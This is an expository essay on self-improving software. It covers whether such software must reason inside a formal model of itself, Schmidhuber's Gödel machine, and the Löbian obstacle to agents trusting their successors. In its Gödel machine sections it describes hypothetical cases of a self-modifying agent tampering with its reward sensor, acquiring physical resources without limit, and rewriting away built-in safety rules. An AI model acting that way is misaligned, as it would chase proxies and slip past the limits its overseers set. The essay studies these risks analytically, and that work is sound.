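# Must self-improving software work through a formal model of its own changes, and would such a model keep it bounded?

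## The argument and the terms it needs

Self-improving software changes its own code, its parameters or the hardware it runs on, and does its work better afterwards. Modest forms of it are common. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) sorted self-changing software by how deep the change goes. Self-modification means only that a program changes itself, which need not improve anything. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code only to hide from detection software. Self-improvement tunes a program to its task and its users, usually with quickly diminishing gains. Recursive self-improvement would also improve the program's ability to improve itself, and the program might replace its original algorithm several times. Yampolskiy knew of no working example of this in 2015.

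When a program has replaced most of its code, it is unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Yampolskiy suggests thinking of it as a program that builds a different system to pursue the same goals. That system is usually called the successor, a term that covers both the program that runs after a self-modification and one that the first program builds to take over its work.

Some writers on AI hold that self-improving software would have to choose its changes inside an explicit, well-defined model of its own code, its hardware and the physics it runs on. Some add that the model would keep the program within limits. The first idea is old. In 1966 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote of a machine that "improves both itself and its model of itself", in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was trying to build self-improving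 AI, made self-understanding part of the definition. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007) defines a self-improving AI as a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself. This makes a self-model necessary by stipulation, but it doesn't show that programs that improve without understanding themselves would need one. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) instead predicts that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation unless their designers counteract the tendency, which is a weaker claim than saying they must.

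Much of the later argument took place on LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and AI, mostly between 2011 and 2013. People on both sides leaned on the idea of a model. Those who feared self-improving AI used it to explain why such a system could become so capable. Sceptics used it to suggest that the system would stay shut up inside its own calculations. Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. Reconstructed from those exchanges, it runs roughly like this:

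1. To choose between possible changes to itself, a program must predict their effects.
2. Prediction needs a model, and a computer can derive consequences only from a model in a precise language.
3. The program is a physical machine. What a change does depends on the code, on the hardware that runs the code, and on the physics that the hardware obeys, so the model must cover all of these.
4. Self-improvement therefore happens inside the model: the program searches among modelled changes and ranks them by modelled results.
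5. What the model does not describe cannot enter the ranking, so the program cannot aim at it.

A formal model is a description of the kind premise 2 calls for, made of axioms, equations or code from which a machine can derive consequences.

In one example from those debates, a program designs an aircraft wing by trying many shapes in a fluid simulator and keeping the one with the best score. The program searches only among numbers in the simulator, although people say that it "optimizes a wing". To optimize a physical wing, it would also need a model that relates those numbers to metal and air, and a way to act on the result. *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, a later LessWrong post, reaches the same conclusion for powerful AI in general. It argues that the real world is too complicated to search directly, so the AI would search a simplified model of it for good actions.

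The premise about physical machinery has support in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), which starts from the observation that an agent can in principle modify itself if it is part of its environment and has versatile means of acting, such as arms and fingers. A robot that can open its own casing can change itself in ways that no description of its source code would list. Even a software rewrite with no errors in its code can overheat the chip.

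The step to a formal model is weaker. A mechanic can predict that a worn belt will snap without deriving this from equations. Similarly, a neural network trained on the results of past changes can score a new one without using axioms. Counting the network as a formal model because a machine derives the score from its code would make the requirement easy to meet, since every program that scores anything would then have a formal model.

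### Two claims, and two versions of one of them

In its strong form, the necessity claim is that a program can improve itself only by working within a formal model of its own changes. A much weaker form is that a program must work within such a model to improve itself reliably.

On the strong version of the argument, a program cannot improve at all without a formal model of its own changes. Biological evolution is an obvious problem for this claim, because it produced eyes and brains through variation and selection, with no model of anything. Genetic algorithms use the same method in software by varying candidate solutions, scoring them and keeping the best. A self-improving program could treat its own code the same way, trying each change and adopting it only if it passes an acceptance test, which is a measured score or trial. A defender can answer that trusting the test is also a prediction,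 since it assumes that a change that did well in the trial will do well later. That seems right, but the assumption is about the test, and the program can act on it without a description of its code or hardware.

Yampolskiy's survey describes two routes to self-improvement. In the first, a program searches possible code for a version it can prove is better. The best-known design is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. In the second, a system with some scientific competence engineers a replacement and tests it. Yampolskiy reports that Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, who work on programs that program themselves, think experiment is the only tractable approach. If they are even partly right, the strong version of the claim is false.

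The weaker version is that a program cannot improve *reliably* without a formal model, meaning that through a long run of changes, each one is a real gain and none undoes earlier gains. Examples of successful trial and error do not refute this, because evolution discards nearly every variation it produces, and a program with only one running copy cannot do the same. In 2013, AI researchers argued at length over whether reliability requires proof or whether tests and ordinary engineering judgement would be enough.

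Many people on LessWrong held the milder view that, in practice, a system needs internal states that track the world to hit an unlikely target in many different settings. This is plausible, but it applies to models in general and doesn't particularly support formal ones.

The bounding claim is that working within a formal model keeps the program's behaviour within limits set in advance. It is separate from the necessity claim. Someone can accept the bounding claim but think that a model is optional and that prudent builders should impose one. Someone can also think that self-improving programs need formal models but are dangerous even with them.

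Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of LessWrong's views on AI risk, gave an early form of the bounding claim in a 2011 essay, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. He argued that an AI that improves itself at some complex task needs design specifications to measure its success against. For an AI built to design paperclips to threaten the world, its creators would have to be skilled enough to give it the ability to take over the universe, yet forget to include limits on time, space and energy in those specifications. Kruel thought this combination unlikely and expected most advanced designs to stop well before they did harm.

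A specification can be used to rank successors even if it contains no limit. "More paperclips per hour" is one example. If a specification does include a limit, the designers chose to add it, since measuring success doesn't require one. Kruel's argument therefore depends more on designers' good sense than on the nature of self-improvement.

The last step of the numbered argument has a second difficulty. A program cannot aim at what its model leaves out, but it can still affect it. Suppose the fluid simulator computes lift and drag but not noise. The program will never select a wing for being loud, but it may well produce a loud one, because a loud shape and a quiet shape with the same lift and drag get the same score. Search also tends to pick out shapes that score highly only because the simulator's equations overrate them.

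The program's builders also cannot close the gap by modelling everything. The program is part of the world it models and smaller than that world, so it has no room for a full, detailed copy.

### Axiom, proof, specification, invariant

An axiom is a statement that a formal system takes as a starting point, without proof. For example, two axioms about adding whole numbers are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). Here S(x) means "the number after x", so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)).

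A proof is a finite list of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Here is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2, where S(x) means the number after x, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). The axiom x + S(y) = S(x + y) gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0). The axiom x + 0 = x gives S(0) + 0 = S(0). Replacing S(0) + 0 with S(0) in the first equation gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)), which is 1 + 1 = 2. A machine can check this proof because checking only requires comparing each line with the axioms and rules.

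Axioms can also describe hardware. A reasonable one is that a memory cell keeps the last value written to it until the next write. Most reasoning about programs relies on something like this, but it is sometimes false because radiation can flip a bit. When that happens, a proof that starts from this axiom remains valid but no longer applies to the physical machine.

A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do or must never do. A specification for a sorting program might require the output to be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. Also requiring the output to contain exactly the items of the input would rule that program out. A program is verified when a machine-checked proof shows that it meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. The empty-list program could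 be verified against the first specification without any error in the proof.

A program that must prove its next version is better first needs a formal definition of "better". Defining it is easy for sorting, because people know what they want from it, and for chess, because the rules define a win. It is harder for mathematics, where the rules are just as strict but don't define an interesting theorem. Yampolskiy notes the same difficulty for self-improvement. In general-purpose software, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to say that the new version is an improvement at all.

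An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that every permitted change preserves. Suppose a program manages two accounts, one with 60 coins and one with 40, and the only permitted operation moves coins between them. The total starts at 100 and no transfer changes it, so we can be sure it is still 100 after any number of transfers without tracing them.

For self-modification, the "changes" are replacements of the program itself. Suppose the first version writes only to files in one folder, and installs a successor only after verifying that the successor also writes only there. This is not enough, because the successor might install a third version without checking it, and the third version could then write anywhere. The property that has to carry over is therefore that a program writes only to the folder and installs only programs that have this whole property. The reasoning then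 works as it did for the accounts, for any number of generations, provided that each version can actually verify the next.

### How a program can contain its own description

The property just described mentions itself, and a program that reasons about its own code has to have that code available. This looks as if it should lead to an infinite regress, like a map of a country so detailed that it shows the map, which shows the map again. It does not, and the reason fits into two sentences:

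> Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who follows the instruction writes down exactly those two sentences. The trick is to use the same text twice, once as an instruction to carry out and once as material to copy. A program that prints its own source code in this way is called a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. More generally, a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 implies that for any computation one can run on a program's source code, there is a program that runs that computation on its own source code.

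A program can have a complete description of itself without being able to predict what it will do. If it tried to work out its next step by first running a full copy of itself, the copy would start by running another copy, and none of them would ever take the step. But the program can derive general facts about its code, just as we can tell that the account program never loses a coin.

### What "bounded" can mean

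People who call a self-improving program bounded may mean any of four things, and a program can be bounded in one sense but not the others.

The plainest kind of bound is a limit on resources, such as an hour of computing time or a fixed amount of memory or energy. Kruel's time, space and energy bounds are of this kind. A commenter on *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* suggested that self-improvement might also slow down without an imposed limit. Laying out circuits and managing memory involve problems for which no fast general method is known, and the slowdown might follow if none exists. The commenter conceded that the cases that arise in practice may be much easier than the worst ones. Either way, the difficulty of these problems is a fact about computation, not evidence that a formal model keeps a program within limits its makers chose.

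A program may also be bounded in the subject matter of its goal. The goal of a chess program concerns positions on a board and has no term for the room the computer stands in. A goal bounded in this way can still leave the use of resources unlimited, as Kruel's own example of computing as many digits of pi as possible shows. The digits of pi are not about the physical world, but "as many as possible" sets no limit on the computers one might use to find them. Kruel thought it far-fetched that an AI with this goal would try to take over the universe to get more digits. He may be right, but the subject of the goal does not rule it out.

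Another kind of bound is a preserved invariant, as in the folder example. Yampolskiy's survey mentions "bounded autonomy", a term from Nivel and colleagues for a system with some elements that self-modification cannot change. The builders get this invariant by freezing part of the system, and its value depends on which part they freeze. For example, an invariant about file access does not limit how much electricity the program uses.

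Finally, the limit may be on the rate of change. For instance, the program might be allowed to alter one module a week, with a person reviewing each alteration. This gives people time to notice problems, but it doesn't limit where the program ends up, because enough small changes can add up to any large one.

Judging either claim for a particular system requires asking what its formal model describes, what the model guarantees, and what it does not cover. For the wing program, the model describes the flow of air over a shape. It guarantees that the chosen shape has the best computed score of all the shapes tried. It does not cover the noise, the cost of the metal, any error in the equations, or the computer that runs the simulator.

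## The Gödel machine: a program that rewrites itself only after a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, produced the most complete design for a program that improves itself inside a formal model. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to their own unprovability.

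### The machine and its state

The machine has a single life, which consists of time steps numbered from 1 to T. At step t, everything inside the machine is one long string of bits, the state s(t). It holds the program, its working memory and any proof in progress. Everything outside the machine is the environment, Env(t). At each step the hardware carries out one elementary operation, and a fixed function F gives the next state:

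> s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1))

Four sections of the string have names: *time* is a clock, *x* holds the inputs, *y* holds the outputs (such as motor commands to a robot), and *p* is the software. At the start, *p* has two parts that share the machine's running time. One is a problem solver, which can be any existing learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for proofs that a proposed change is worth making.

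A utility function u measures success. In the standard version it is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

> u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and E_μ[… | s, Env] is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability given the present state and environment. μ stands for the probabilities that govern the environment, which may be known only to belong to some set M. Schmidhuber also allows other utility functions, such as one based on the worst case instead of the average.

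### Six groups of axioms

The proof searcher starts from axioms that the designers write into the initial program. They fall into six groups:

- Hardware axioms express F in logical notation. One example concerns the instruction pointer, the number that tells a processor where its next instruction is. If the pointer holds n, and neither a jump nor an overflow is due, then it holds n + 1 at the next step.
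- Reward axioms fix the cost of each hardware instruction and each output, and the value of certain inputs. In one example the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- Environment axioms restrict how inputs can follow from outputs. They can be very weak (the environment follows some computable probability distribution) or strong enough to predict every input.
- Uncertainty and string axioms supply ordinary arithmetic, calculus, probability theory and rules for handling strings of bits.
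- Initial-state axioms give the contents of s(1), including the full text of the program. The program contains the axioms, so the axioms describe a text that they are part of. The trick behind the quine makes this possible.
- Utility axioms define u.

The model therefore covers the code, the hardware and the surroundings, as the necessity claim requires. The designers determine how much physics it contains when they write the environment axioms.

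### How the searcher builds a proof

The searcher runs many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, and each tries to write a proof. Six instructions are critical, including these five. *Get-axiom* adds an axiom to the proof. *Apply-rule* applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines and adds the result, or stops the technique if the rule does not fit. *Delete-theorem* removes a line to free memory. *Set-switchprog* sets the variable *switchprog* to a candidate program for carrying out a rewrite. *Check* tests whether the proof has reached its goal.

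The sixth instruction, *state2theorem*, reads part of the machine's memory and adds the contents to the proof as a time-stamped theorem, for example that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555. This lets a proof use inputs from the environment. The machine can also run a piece of code and use the result, which Schmidhuber notes is sometimes the fastest way to learn what a program outputs. Some memory cells change while the machine is reading them, so the instruction first checks that the cells it is about to read will stay the same until it finishes.

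No other instruction can add to the proof, so every line is an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines or an observation. A line can be false only if an axiom is false or the machine has a fault.

The searcher divides its time among the techniques by length. If the language has K instructions, a technique of length l gets roughly 1/K^l of the time. Schmidhuber proves that if some technique w with share P(w) could write the proof in f steps, the searcher needs at most about f/P(w) steps. He calls this optimal in order, because the factor 1/P(w) stays the same as the problems get harder. The factor can still be enormous. With ten instructions in the language, a technique 20 instructions long gets a share of 10⁻²⁰. A proof it could write in a thousand steps might take the searcher 10²³ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps a second.

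The machine may rewrite its own proof searcher to be faster, but the original searcher has to find the proof for the first such rewrite. Schmidhuber's conclusion leaves open which useful theorems the designers should supply as extra axioms so that the machine need not derive them.

### The target theorem and the switch

The searcher's goal is a theorem of this form:

> u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁)]

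The time t₁ is a step in the near future, because checking and switching take time. The *switchbit* is a bit in the machine's memory, where 1 means "run switchprog" and 0 means "carry on with p". The symbol ⊕ means "with this one bit set as follows", so both sides concern the same state at t₁ except for that bit. The theorem is that the expected utility of switching at t₁, on the left, is greater than the expected utility of carrying on, on the right, which includes further searching.

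When a proof ends in such a theorem, *check* confirms that t₁ has not yet passed, sets the switchbit to 1, waits until the clock has passed t₁, and hands control to switchprog. Switchprog cannot run any other way. Once running, it can overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher, but not the clock or the input cells, which belong to the hardware.

### A toy rewrite

Suppose a machine has 1,000 lists left to sort. It loses one point for each step it spends on sorting or switching routines, and a billion points for each wrongly sorted list. The proof search runs in idle time without penalty. The current routine takes 500,000 steps per list. The searcher has found one that takes at most 20,000, and installing it would take 100,000 steps.

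The old routine would need 500,000,000 steps for the remaining lists. The new one would need 1,000 × 20,000 + 100,000 = 20,100,000, saving 479,900,000 steps. To establish this, the machine must prove from its axioms that 1,000 more lists will arrive, that the new routine sorts every possible list correctly, and that it never takes more than 20,000 steps on this hardware. Testing the new routine on a sample of lists would not be enough.

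This does not yet prove the target theorem, because the alternative to switching is to carry on with p, which keeps searching and might find an even faster routine a minute later. The machine therefore needs a lower limit on how many steps waiting would take. Suppose it can prove that no other rewrite can take effect before it has sorted the next list, and that no routine can sort a list in fewer than 19,800 steps. Waiting then takes at least 500,000 + 999 × 19,800 = 20,280,200 steps, which is 180,200 more than switching now, and the target theorem follows.

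Suppose the best lower limit it can prove is 10,000 steps a list. Waiting might then take as few as 10,490,000 steps, and the argument fails, although any engineer would install the new routine. The machine could instead try to argue that switching now does not rule out a faster routine later, because the new program keeps the proof searcher. But this argument depends on what the searcher will accept in future, and therefore on whether the machine can trust proofs it has not yet found. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes such trust hard to justify.

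Schmidhuber is more hopeful about simple cases. He suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the short time it takes to install. He points out that the machine only has to show which utility is larger, not calculate either one. But in the sorting example, even this required a claim about everything the searcher might find later.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

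Schmidhuber's main result is a global optimality theorem. It assumes that the utility function can be written in the formal language and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. Under these conditions, whenever the machine switches to a new program, starting that program has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

The proof is short because the target theorem already contains the result. Carrying on with p means carrying on with the search, so the right side of the inequality covers every rewrite the searcher might find later. If one of them made waiting worthwhile, the inequality would be false. Schmidhuber also thinks the machine will not make a change that spoils later ones, because the utility of a switch includes the effects of the rewrites it leads to. A relaxed version of the theorem replaces > with ≥ and lets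 the machine make any change that provably does not lower utility.

"Globally optimal" here means better than waiting, relative to the machine's searcher, axioms and utility function. A much better program may exist that the searcher would never reach.

Consistent axioms are also not enough to guarantee that a rewrite is an improvement. Suppose the hardware axioms are consistent but false of this computer, because they leave out the time it takes to fetch data from slow memory. The new sorting routine fetches a lot of that data, so on the real machine it takes 600,000 steps per list, and the rewrite makes sorting slower.

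A false axiom can do worse damage when an observation contradicts it. Suppose the axioms imply that a memory cell holds 0, but *state2theorem* reads a 1 because radiation has flipped the bit. The proof then contains a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including a target theorem for a ruinous rewrite. Schmidhuber acknowledges that all physical hardware makes errors and proposes axioms that give probabilities instead of certainties. A surprising reading would then be unlikely but not contradictory, though the guarantee would still depend on the probabilities being right.

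### Is the model necessary?

A working Gödel machine would show that a program can improve itself entirely inside a formal model, but not that every self-improving program needs one. Schmidhuber's earlier work counts against such a need. He and his colleagues built learners that changed their own learning procedures, using a method called the success-story algorithm. From time to time, the algorithm used measurements of reward to find and undo self-modifications that had not led to faster reward. Schmidhuber reports that these learners solved a complex task in a partly observable environment. He regards the method as much weaker in theory than the Gödel machine, but it produced improvement without proofs.

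Even the Gödel machine can change without a proof. Its initial problem solver can be a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which adjusts its own parameters as it receives rewards. The machine needs a proof only when it switches programs.

Schmidhuber argues that a machine with one life cannot find out by trial which of two lifelong strategies earns more reward, because the first full trial would use up its life. With a proof, it can compare the two without carrying out either. This is a good argument for prediction, but prediction does not require proof, so the argument supports the weaker claim about reliability more than the strong one.

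The proof requirement also forces the Gödel machine to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided that an algorithm can list the axioms. With limited time and memory, the machine also misses improvements whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves a target theorem.

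He answers that if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". This is a fair point about certainty but a less convincing one about improvement, because people constantly adopt changes they cannot prove to be good. They test them, keep the old version and go back to it if something breaks. The sorting routine that failed for lack of a better lower limit is one such change.

### Does the model keep the machine within limits?

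The machine can change almost any part of itself. Schmidhuber lists rewrites that replace or add to the axioms, alter the utility function or change the form of the target theorem. He expects the machine to usually keep looking for proofs, but not always. If the best way to earn reward is to repeat one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete the proof searcher to save time, and later changes would then no longer require a proof.

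The machine may rewrite even its utility function, but it must first prove the change useful according to the *present* one. Schmidhuber cites this requirement in reply to the worry that the machine might adopt a bogus utility function that promises huge rewards. If the axioms are true, each version of the machine therefore acts in the interest of the original utility function. A designer who wants some other limit, such as one on energy use, has to write it into that function.

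A function without such limits permits many kinds of change. Schmidhuber sees no reason why the machine should not extend its own hardware. In his example, a machine with a life of 100 years might prove that it gains by spending ten of them building faster computers, using physical resources from its environment.

The utility function also covers only what the axioms define. In the example with the two input bits, reward depends on which bits arrive. The designers presumably want the robot to do the task those bits are meant to signal, but the axiom does not mention that task. If the machine could prove that the surest way to get the bits is to tamper with the sensor, the target theorem would favour tampering. Schmidhuber's reply about bogus utility functions does not address this case, because tampering with the sensor leaves the utility function unchanged.

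*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the proof searcher as part of the changeable state, and distinguishes a proof of higher utility from a proof that the machine can decide questions beyond its computing resources. If everything the machine uses is computable from a fixed set of resources, rewriting also cannot take it past what those resources can compute, whatever its designers choose. All software has a limit of this kind, so the limit is little help in judging whether a given program is safe.

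### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, then a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group, described his work on implementing the Gödel machine in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. He had built Sleight, a programming system whose programs can read and change their own code, their variables and the record of what they are currently doing. It was meant to run a problem solver, a searcher and a scheduler that divides time between them. The searcher would be free to alter all three. Steunebrink split the machine's operation into blocks so small that a program on an ordinary desktop computer had about 50 million chances a second to stop and inspect itself.

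He considered that part of the problem solved. Sleight lacked the part that would make it a Gödel machine. He was still working on a description of how the system operates that a program running on it could use; a Gödel machine's hardware axioms provide such a description. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that included the prover itself. He named Löb's theorem as another possible obstacle.

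Steunebrink said that a process in Sleight can easily cripple itself but cannot crash the virtual machine, the layer of software that runs it. This firm limit came from the virtual machine, not from a proof. He also doubted that one could start a Gödel machine and then just wait. He thought people might have to spend a lot of time with a growing system, testing it now and then and correcting it, to keep it stable.

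Later projects have kept the name but don't require proofs. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe a system that accepts a change when the statistical evidence of improvement is strong enough, and that limits the total risk of bad changes over the whole run. They state that this guarantee is weaker than a proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark scores.

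### A claimed equivalence with introspective programs

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang connect the Gödel machine with language models in a July 2026 preprint, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They describe an "introspective self-improvement program" that recovers its own source code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version. They prove that this program is equivalent to a Gödel machine. Two systems are equivalent in their sense if they start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order, and behave identically between rewrites.

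The theorem applies only after one replaces the program's evaluator with a checker for proofs of Schmidhuber's target theorem, and its modifier with a proof searcher of Schmidhuber's kind. The program also receives a set of axioms and a utility function. It then accepts, by definition, exactly the changes that a Gödel machine accepts, so the equivalence is not surprising. The theorem shows that one can build a Gödel machine around a self-simulating program, but it does not cover programs that judge their changes in some other way. Zhang and colleagues do not prove it of any language model, and they call current models "quasi-introspective", with partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves.

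Another theorem in the preprint proves a weaker version of the necessity claim. If a finite program can compute and make any edit to any part of itself, with nobody supplying its source code from outside, it must contain a description of itself from which it can reconstruct the whole. This description can be much less than a formal model, since it need not cover the hardware or the physics, or predict whether an edit will help. The proof also assumes that a program changes itself by writing out its complete successor. A program that overwrites one routine in place can leave the rest alone without being able to reproduce it.

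Zhang and colleagues also argue against the bounding claim. They say no safety rule in a program's own code is secure, because some sequence of self-modifications rewrites it, so a firm limit needs an enforcer that the program cannot alter. The advice is sensible, and Sleight's virtual machine is a small example of it, but the theorem shows less than they claim. Its proof replaces the program's evaluator with one that accepts every change, and the program's modifier with one that works through all possible programs. By the preprint's own definitions, however, the evaluator and modifier already in a program determine its next version. If the modifier always returns the code unchanged, a safety rule in that code stays there permanently.

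## Agents that must trust their successors' proofs: the obstacle from Löb's theorem

The Gödel machine could not always justify installing a faster sorting routine, because it could not trust proofs it had yet to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this difficulty in a 2013 draft on "tiling agents" for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. They asked when a program that acts on proofs can approve a successor of the same design. If it can, that successor can approve another, and the design repeats across generations like tiles on a floor.

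### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal G and a theory T, which is a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions. Let G be "no file outside the folder ever changes". The agent takes an action b only after finding a proof in T that b achieves G. Two symbols help in following the argument:

- T ⊢ P means that there is a proof of P in T. This is a remark about T, made from outside.
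- □P is the statement "there is a proof of P in T", written in the language of T. Arithmetic can express it because a proof is a finite list of symbols, which one can encode as a number.

Suppose the agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T and G. The agent needs a proof that building the successor achieves G.

1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor does b only after finding a proof that b achieves G. So if the successor does b, then □(b → G), where → means "if … then".
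2. The agent needs to conclude that b really does achieve G, whichever b the successor picks. That is, it needs b → G without the □.
3. To get from one to the other, it needs this for every possible action b:

> □(b → G) → (b → G)

In words, if T proves that an action achieves the goal, then the action does achieve it. Anyone willing to use T would accept this, but T itself cannot prove it in general.

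The agent could avoid step 3 if it knew which action the successor would take, since it could then look for a proof about that action directly. But a successor is most useful when it finds actions that the agent would not have found. Approving a stronger reasoner without foreseeing what it will do is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had trouble writing characters much cleverer than himself. A chess beginner can be confident of losing to a strong program without predicting its moves, and would play as well as the program if they could predict them all. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) requires any theory of trust between agents to base that trust on general properties of the successor, because its particular actions are unknown.

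### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published the relevant theorem in 1955. It holds for any theory T with an algorithm for listing its axioms and enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs:

> If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. A theory can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only when it can prove the statement itself.

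Suppose T could prove, for every statement P, that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that 0 = 1, and therefore every other statement. Restricting P to statements about actions does not help much. If T proved the formula in step 3 for every action b, it would also prove that every action, including erasing the whole disk, achieves G.

The proof of the theorem uses three facts about □:

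- If T proves A, then T also proves □A.
- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- T proves that if □A, then □□A.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself by the same trick as a quine. T proves that L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", or in symbols L ↔ (□L → P). The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that L is provable. Then □L → P is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
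2. By the third fact, □L is also provable. Putting the two together, P is provable. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ (□L → □P).
3. Now use the assumption of the theorem, T ⊢ (□P → P). It follows that T ⊢ (□L → P).
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L.
5. By the first fact, T ⊢ □L. With step 3, this gives T ⊢ P.

The three facts also hold outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and philosophers use to describe rational agents, become inconsistent once they can express sentences like L. It proposes two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

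Limiting the length of proofs, as real computers must, does not remove the obstacle either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states Andrew Critch's version of the theorem for proofs of at most k symbols. Let P(k) be a statement about the number k. If T proves, for all large k, that P(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most k symbols, then P(k) has such a proof once k is large enough.

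Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Suppose two copies play each other, and let P be "both cooperate". If P is provable, both programs find a proof and cooperate, so □P → P follows from their code. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable, so they cooperate. A proof of P makes P true because the programs act on it, whereas a proof that a successor's plan will work doesn't make the plan work.

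### An argument the designers can use and the agent cannot

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that closely resembles the Gödel machine. The agent has a fallback action, which can be as simple as doing nothing. A component called the suggester proposes another action and a proof in T that this action is at least as good as the fallback. The suggester may be clever, but the designers do not fully trust it, so the agent checks the proof and uses the fallback if the proof is invalid.

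The designers can argue that this agent never does worse than its fallback. It either takes the fallback or has a proof in T that its action is at least as good, and what T proves is true. The agent cannot use the same argument for a successor of the same design, because it cannot prove that whatever T proves is true.

Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a Gödel machine cannot justify rewriting itself into another Gödel machine that uses the same theory, T. They also find a problem on the other side of Schmidhuber's inequality, the value of carrying on. The machine can't prove that carrying on would be worse than rewriting, because it can't rule out that T is inconsistent. If T were inconsistent, the searcher might find a contradiction and use it to "prove" that some rewrite is worthwhile, and that rewrite might happen to be the best one possible.

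The sorting example avoids this second problem because its proof establishes a limit on how fast *any* routine can sort, whatever the searcher accepts later. Even there, the new program would have to stop searching until it had sorted the lists, or the machine would need to prove that the searcher would not accept a ruinous rewrite in the meantime.

### The button that nobody presses

Giving the agent the missing trust as an extra axiom fails, because Löb's theorem makes a theory inconsistent if it includes the axiom that everything it proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares describe how an agent with this kind of trust can go wrong even without strange sentences like L.

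The agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice again. It can argue that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can do nothing now. The same argument works at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

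An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't make this argument, because it can't assume that its later proofs will be right. It fails to justify waiting, so it presses the button. The agent's inability to trust its own theory, called the Löbian obstacle, therefore prevents procrastination here, and a way around the obstacle is not much use if it brings procrastination back.

### Ways round the obstacle within logic

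The simplest proposal, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss, gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ has the axioms of T₀ and also, for every statement P, the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P". T₂ adds the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on. No theory has such axioms about itself, so the obstacle from Löb's theorem doesn't arise.

Suppose a program starts with T₅ and replaces itself on the first of each month, beginning in January:

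| Month | Theory in use | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| January | T₅ | one that uses T₄ |
| February | T₄ | one that uses T₃ |
| March | T₃ | one that uses T₂ |
| April | T₂ | one that uses T₁ |
| May | T₁ | one that uses T₀ |
| June | T₀ | none, by this argument |

The program gets five successors and then has to stop. If its designers started with a billion theories instead, the series would last almost 32 years at one rewrite a second. But each generation can prove less than the one before, which is odd for a program meant to improve itself. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code alone also counts as choosing a successor, so the program cannot use this argument to justify staying as it is either. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this solution particularly satisfactory.

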